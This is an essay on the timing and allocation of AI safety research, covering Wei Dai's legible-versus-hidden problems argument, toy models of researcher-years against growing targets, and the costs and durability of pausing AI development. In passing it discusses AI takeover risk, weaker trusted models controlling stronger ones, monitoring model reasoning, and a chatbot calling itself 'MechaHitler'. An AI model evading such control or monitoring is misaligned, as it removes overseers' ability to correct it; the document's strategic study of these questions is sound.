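Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argued in 2025 that some successful safety work could make matters worse. He divides safety problems into legible ones, which company leaders and policymakers can understand, and illegible ones, which they overlook or find obscure. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a powerful system while they can see an unsolved problem with it, but they go ahead once researchers have solved the legible problems, even if illegible ones remain. Solving legible problems therefore leaves less time to solve illegible ones, and Dai concludes that the value of this work may be low or even negative.

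Suppose, as a simple model, that the visible problems need 1,500 researcher-years, and the field devotes 150 a year to them and 50 a year to a hidden problem. Deployment comes after ten years, when the visible problems are solved and the hidden problem has received 500 researcher-years. If the field adds 15 researchers to the visible problems, deployment comes after about nine years, and the hidden problem receives only 455. Under a log-uniform belief about the effort the hidden problem requires, spanning four orders of magnitude, this lowers the chance of solving it by one percentage point. Assigning the same 15 people to the hidden problem instead would raise that chance by nearly three points.

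Extra work on visible problems moves a deadline but does not change the difficulty of the hidden problem. The result still resembles a strong response from an opponent, because for every 1% of extra effort on visible problems, the hidden problem will have received about 1% less work by the deadline.

The most common reply to Dai's argument is that leaders don't wait for problems to be solved before deploying. One of Dai's readers noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another suspected that competition would push companies to deploy a system even if they could see a 20% chance of catastrophe. In the model, if the deployment date is fixed regardless of what researchers achieve, extra work on visible problems takes no time away from hidden ones and makes a visible failure less likely.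 Whether this work helps or harms therefore depends on how much an unsolved problem delays deployment. Companies sometimes hold a model back, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview, but a delay of weeks or months is much shorter than Dai's argument needs.

Dai discusses a reply, drawn from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that some hidden problems may be impossible to work on until researchers have solved a visible one. For example, aligning much stronger systems may require skills that people learn by aligning present ones. This is a good reason to do the visible work at some point, but a weaker reason to do it faster. If leaders deploy a system as soon as the visible problems are solved, researchers learn the same amount from solving them at any speed, and working faster only leaves less time to use what they learned. The reply is stronger if leaders don't wait for the visible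 problems to be solved, or if work on a visible problem reveals hidden ones, giving leaders a new reason to wait.

Other readers distrusted the form of the argument. One said it resembles a general case against improving anything because people will respond badly to the improvement. The usual answer to such a case, this reader said, is that good things are good. Dai replied that people who build more capable AI could defend their work the same way, since they too want a safe and capable system in the end and could leave the precautions to somebody else. Several readers asked for examples of hidden problems, and Dai later published a list of those he had tried to make more visible.

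Dai advises making hidden problems visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. In the model, a newly visible problem that needs 300 researcher-years delays deployment by two years at the field's current pace, which gives researchers time for any problems that are still hidden. Like the rest of his argument, this assumes that leaders respond to the problems they can see. If they don't, revealing another one will not delay deployment, though it may still attract researchers to it.

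## When to spend effort, and when to slow the target instead

Dai's argument was about the order in which researchers take up AI safety problems, but timing matters for every moving target. A funder with a fixed sum can pay for research now, save the money for research later, or use it to slow the target.

### Growing targets and ageing work

A field can fall behind because its task grows or because its finished work goes out of date, and the two are easy to confuse. When chemicals spread through groundwater, the cleanup crew has more to remove, though every barrel it has already removed still counts. Surveyors charting a shifting sandbank have the same amount to chart, but last year's depth measurements are now partly wrong.

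In the earlier example, a field has done 100 researcher-years of work and adds 60 a year, on a problem that needs between 100 and 100,000 (w = 6.9). Suppose first that the requirement grows by 20% a year and old work keeps its value. Relative effort then peaks after 3.3 years, when the field has done 300 researcher-years of work. Extra work done at any time before then adds equally to the chance of success.

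Now suppose that the requirement is fixed, but old work goes out of date at a yearly rate q of 20%. The stock of useful work is

stock after t years = r/q − (r/q − z₀)·e^(−qt)

which settles at r/q, or 300 researcher-years. That happens to be the total at the peak in the first case, but the stock approaches it slowly, reaching 197 after 3.3 years and 273 after ten. Work done s years before a given date has shrunk by a factor of e^(−qs) when the date arrives, so later work counts for more. The table shows how much one extra researcher-year adds to the chance of a solution within ten years.

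| When the extra researcher-year arrives | Requirement grows 20% a year (percentage points) | Old work ages 20% a year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.048 | 0.007 |
| Year 3 | 0.048 | 0.013 |
| Year 5 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Year 9 | 0 | 0.043 |

These figures are for small additions to a steady budget. A field that could do ten years' work at once would have a 28% chance of success, whether the target grows or the work ages. With steady work, the chance is 6% if the target grows and 15% if the work ages. But few fields can find 600 trained researchers at short notice.

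A field's required effort can grow while its old work ages, and then the two rates add up. If both rates are 20% a year, relative effort peaks after only 1.4 years and the chance of success is below 2%.

Nobody has measured how fast AI safety research loses its value. Cook, who supplied the inputs for Cook and Corlouer's spending model, guessed 3% a year, with a range of 1 to 20%. He reasoned that between 1 and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if advanced AI arrived in 2050. That implies a loss of 4 to 16% a year over 28 years, so his 3% looks low. The appendix divides by 38 years instead of 28. He expected influence over AI developers to fade much faster, at 25% a year. At Cook's rates, research done ten years before it is needed keeps about three-quarters of its value, while influence keeps about a twelfth.

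### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival. His reason for waiting was "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to judge what will help. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may later find that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway.

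Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. He expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. A tenfold loss over 25 years is about 9% a year, so in the formulas nearsightedness works like ageing at that rate. The cause is different because research done too early may never have been useful, unlike an old chart of a sandbank, which was right when the surveyors drew it.

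Other kinds of work are better done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course sooner wastes less effort. Training and better organisation help for longer if they come first. Growth compounds, and Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended focusing mostly on this preparatory work for the following decade, and doing more research on specific risks after that.

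When the target grows fast, recruiting has less time to multiply effort. If the return on recruiting grows at 25% a year, it takes about 18 years to reach a hundredfold. In the example, relative effort peaks after 3.3 years, when a researcher-year spent on recruiting has produced only 2.3 researcher-years. That is still better than one researcher-year of direct work if the recruits become productive before the peak. Recruiting is worth much more if it can keep the whole field growing faster than the target, because relative effort then never peaks.

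Ord was least sure about serial depth, the idea that some research must happen in stages, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) gives it some theoretical support. In its model, somebody with a deadline can either pursue a first idea, which may be hopeless, or look for an alternative, which will take more time to develop into a solution. If they don't need to save effort, it is best to look for alternatives first and return to the first idea when time gets short. If they do, it can be best to start with the first idea, because a quick success would save work, even though this lowers the overall chance of success. A growing target sets a similar deadline, so exploratory research should generally come well before the peak.

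### Early and late deadlines

After writing his essay, Ord added a reason for doing some specific research early, which he credited to Cotton-Barratt. If a risk arrives soon, few people will have worked on it by then, so each unit of work makes more difference. This is the one-over-resources rule applied to all the effort a problem will receive by a deadline. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report applied this form of the rule in two models, with opposite results.

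The first model takes other people's later work as given and multiplies ratios for likelihood, relevance and total effort. Under this model, extra work was about three times as valuable on the early problem.

In the second model, a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger. With logarithmic returns, a lasting 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline comes. Total future effort therefore drops out, and what matters is how much work each problem has received so far. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought that the late problem had received three times as much, and that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival:

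value of early work / value of late work = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Cotton-Barratt thought this model's assumptions unrealistically favoured late work. Its result also reverses if early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival, and his colleagues' estimates of that ratio ran from 0.17 to 1.7. The first model is even more sensitive to its inputs. Multiplying the lowest estimates of all three gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153.

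Neither model allows for the late problem being harder. Suppose the early problem needs between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years and will receive 1,000, while the late one will receive 10,000. If they are equally hard, their chances of success are 33% and 67%. If the late problem is ten times as hard, its chance falls to 33%. In both cases, an extra researcher-year raises the late problem's chance of success by a tenth as much as it would raise the early problem's. If the late problem is 200 times as hard, it needs at least 20,000 researcher-years, more than it will receive even with a small contribution, so that contribution adds nothing. Extra difficulty would make a small contribution to the late problem more valuable only if the field were otherwise certain to solve it.

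It is unclear whether later AI would be harder to make safe. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They expect the risk of an AI takeover to be lower in the later worlds, because the safety field would have had longer to grow and progress after automation would probably be slower, giving weaker, trusted models more time to help control stronger ones.

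But MacAskill and Taylor also suggest that present methods may be unusually safe, because models learn a lot about human values from human writing. A later system might come from a different method, such as training from scratch to win at strategy games. That would raise the effort required and make much of today's research on language models obsolete. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, that loss of relevance would shift the balance further towards the early problem. The loss would matter less for money or recruits, since both can move to the new problem.

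For work against AI takeover, MacAskill and Taylor conclude that researchers who can start immediately have the most influence if automation comes within a few years, and that funders have the most if it comes in closer to ten years. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney similarly advises people to plan for different dates even when they agree about which are likely, with staff at leading AI companies concentrating on very early dates and high-school students on later ones.

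### Leaving a problem to later workers

*Neglectedness should account for AI labour* (2026) argues that a neglectedness score should count all the effort a problem would otherwise receive, including future work by AI. It suggests replacing neglectedness with whether a problem is "non-puntable", meaning that it can't be left until later. Hardly anyone now works on infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes of infinite value, but that is a poor reason to start if AI systems will soon do it better.

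The proposal gives four reasons why a problem might not be worth leaving:

- The solution has a deadline. Safety tests before a product launch, for example, have to happen before the launch.
- People need the solution before they can use the AI workers. Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be necessary for using human-level AI safely, so human-level AI would come too late to develop it.
- AI systems may be bad at the work, or people may not trust them to do it.
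- Nobody may assign AI systems to the problem, perhaps because it is obscure, taboo or against the interests of AI developers.

This is close to Cotton-Barratt's 2015 rule with AI labour added to the total. It improves on a score based on present spending, but a growing target complicates it. In the example, the requirement grows to 7.4 times its original size in ten years. By then the field has done 700 researcher-years of work and would need 1,138 to match its relative effort at the peak. A burst of 400 researcher-years from AI systems at that point would not raise the chance of success. A burst of 10,000 would raise it from 6% to 39%, and a researcher-year today would then add only about a thirty-sixth of what it adds without the AI work. Whether to leave a growing problem to AI systems therefore depends on how much work they will do and how soon.

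### What one percentage point of growth is worth

Instead of adding effort, a funder could try to slow the target. For a requirement that grows at a constant rate g, the earlier formula for the chance of success can be written as

chance of ever succeeding = (ln(z\*/z₀) − g·t\*)/w

where t\* is the number of years until relative effort peaks and z\* is the total effort at that point. A small change in g also moves the peak, but relative effort is level there, so the shift makes almost no difference. Cutting g by one percentage point therefore raises the chance by

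0.01·t\*/w

Lowering the growth rate of the required effort by one percentage point has the same effect as raising total effort at the peak by t\* per cent, where t\* is the number of years until the peak.

In the example, the peak comes after 3.3 years at 300 researcher-years, so cutting the target's growth rate by one percentage point a year is worth 3.3% of 300, or about 10 researcher-years. This raises the chance of success by about half a percentage point. If the funder can get that cut for less than the cost of 10 researcher-years, slowing the target is the better use of money.

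Slowing the target is worth more to a well-funded field. If a field does 240 researcher-years of work a year, the peak comes after 4.6 years, when the total has reached 1,200, and one point less growth is worth 55 researcher-years. A deadline also makes slowing worth more if the solution has to pass a single test on that date. A field that will have done 1,300 researcher-years by a deadline ten years away gains as much from one point less growth as from 130 more researcher-years.

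For larger changes, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of annual effort to the initial keep-up rate. Halving the target's growth from 20% to 10% therefore raises the chance from 6% to 14%, as much as doubling the budget to 120 would. Either way, the field does up to 500 more researcher-years of work before the peak. Slower growth spreads this work over 8.3 years instead of 4.2, so people may wait longer for a solution.

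Doctors slow a target by using antibiotics carefully, and a software company can slow one by releasing less new code. A small donor can easily pay for a researcher-year but can rarely fund a one-point cut in growth. But slower growth helps with every problem that shares the target. If 20 AI safety problems like the one in the example all get harder as AI becomes more capable, a one-point cut is worth about 200 researcher-years in total.

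### The costs of slowing

Slowing a target can mean giving up something valuable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. He asks how long people alive today should want to wait while safety research lowers the risk.

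Suppose launching superintelligence now would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait is 2.6 years if research halves the risk every year, eight months if research lowers it by 10% a year, and zero if research makes no progress. These results leave out future generations, and Bostrom says one would need to consider other factors before deciding what is best overall. Giving weight to people not yet born could justify a much longer wait.

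People could keep benefiting from existing AI systems during a pause in development. Tom Reed summarises the views of a speaker who is relatively unconcerned about the effect on economic growth, because society could spend years learning to use current models better. This is a good answer to worries about ordinary business uses, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because the main benefit he cites is medicine that current models cannot provide.

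### When slowing the target also slows the work

If slowing the target also slows research on the problem, the benefit can disappear. The chance of success depends on the ratio of annual effort to growth, so halving both leaves the chance at 6% and doubles the time the field takes.

This is a serious concern for AI because safety researchers learn from the systems companies build. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up sharply once researchers can study the first system capable of becoming a superintelligence. He therefore often favours reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

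In Gan's model of an AI company, an early pause can work nearly as well as a later one, even if safety research becomes more productive over time. In the main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, lowers the risk to 15%. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end of development, and half of the early knowledge is lost along the way, the best time to pause is after about nine months. This leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the company's research computing raises the risk by about five percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous system.

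### When slowing only postpones the growth

A target may also catch up after a pause. Suppose the requirement in the example stays still for two years, then jumps to where it would have been without the pause. The field reaches 220 researcher-years before the jump, which raises its chance of success from 6% to 11%. If growth had resumed from the lower level instead, the chance would have been 12%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes during the pause, even if the pause only postpones the growth.

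This holds only if a solution found during the pause keeps working afterwards. If it has to pass a test after the jump, and the date of the test hasn't moved, the pause gains nothing. Delaying the test doesn't help either if the target keeps growing faster than the total work done. A field that adds 120 researcher-years a year to a total of 1,300 is growing by 9% a year. If the target keeps growing by 20% a year, each year of delay lowers the chance of success by about 1.6 percentage points. If the target and the test are both put on hold for two years while the work continues, the chance rises from 8% to 11%.

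For AI, Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, making later progress faster and more dangerous. He also notes that development might move elsewhere. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models both effects for a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, so if the leader stops, the follower slows down too and needs a year to catch up. But computing power keeps doubling every six months. After two years of a joint pause, a country that secretly resumed work could catch up in less than six months, leaving the other side less time to respond.

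In Gan's example, both countries have enough reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, much shorter than the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If both countries also carry out matching safety research that each can verify, the agreement lasts for 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32 months. These durations are illustrative because the inputs are assumptions. In the model, the safety research makes later systems less dangerous and also gives both countries more reason to continue the pause.
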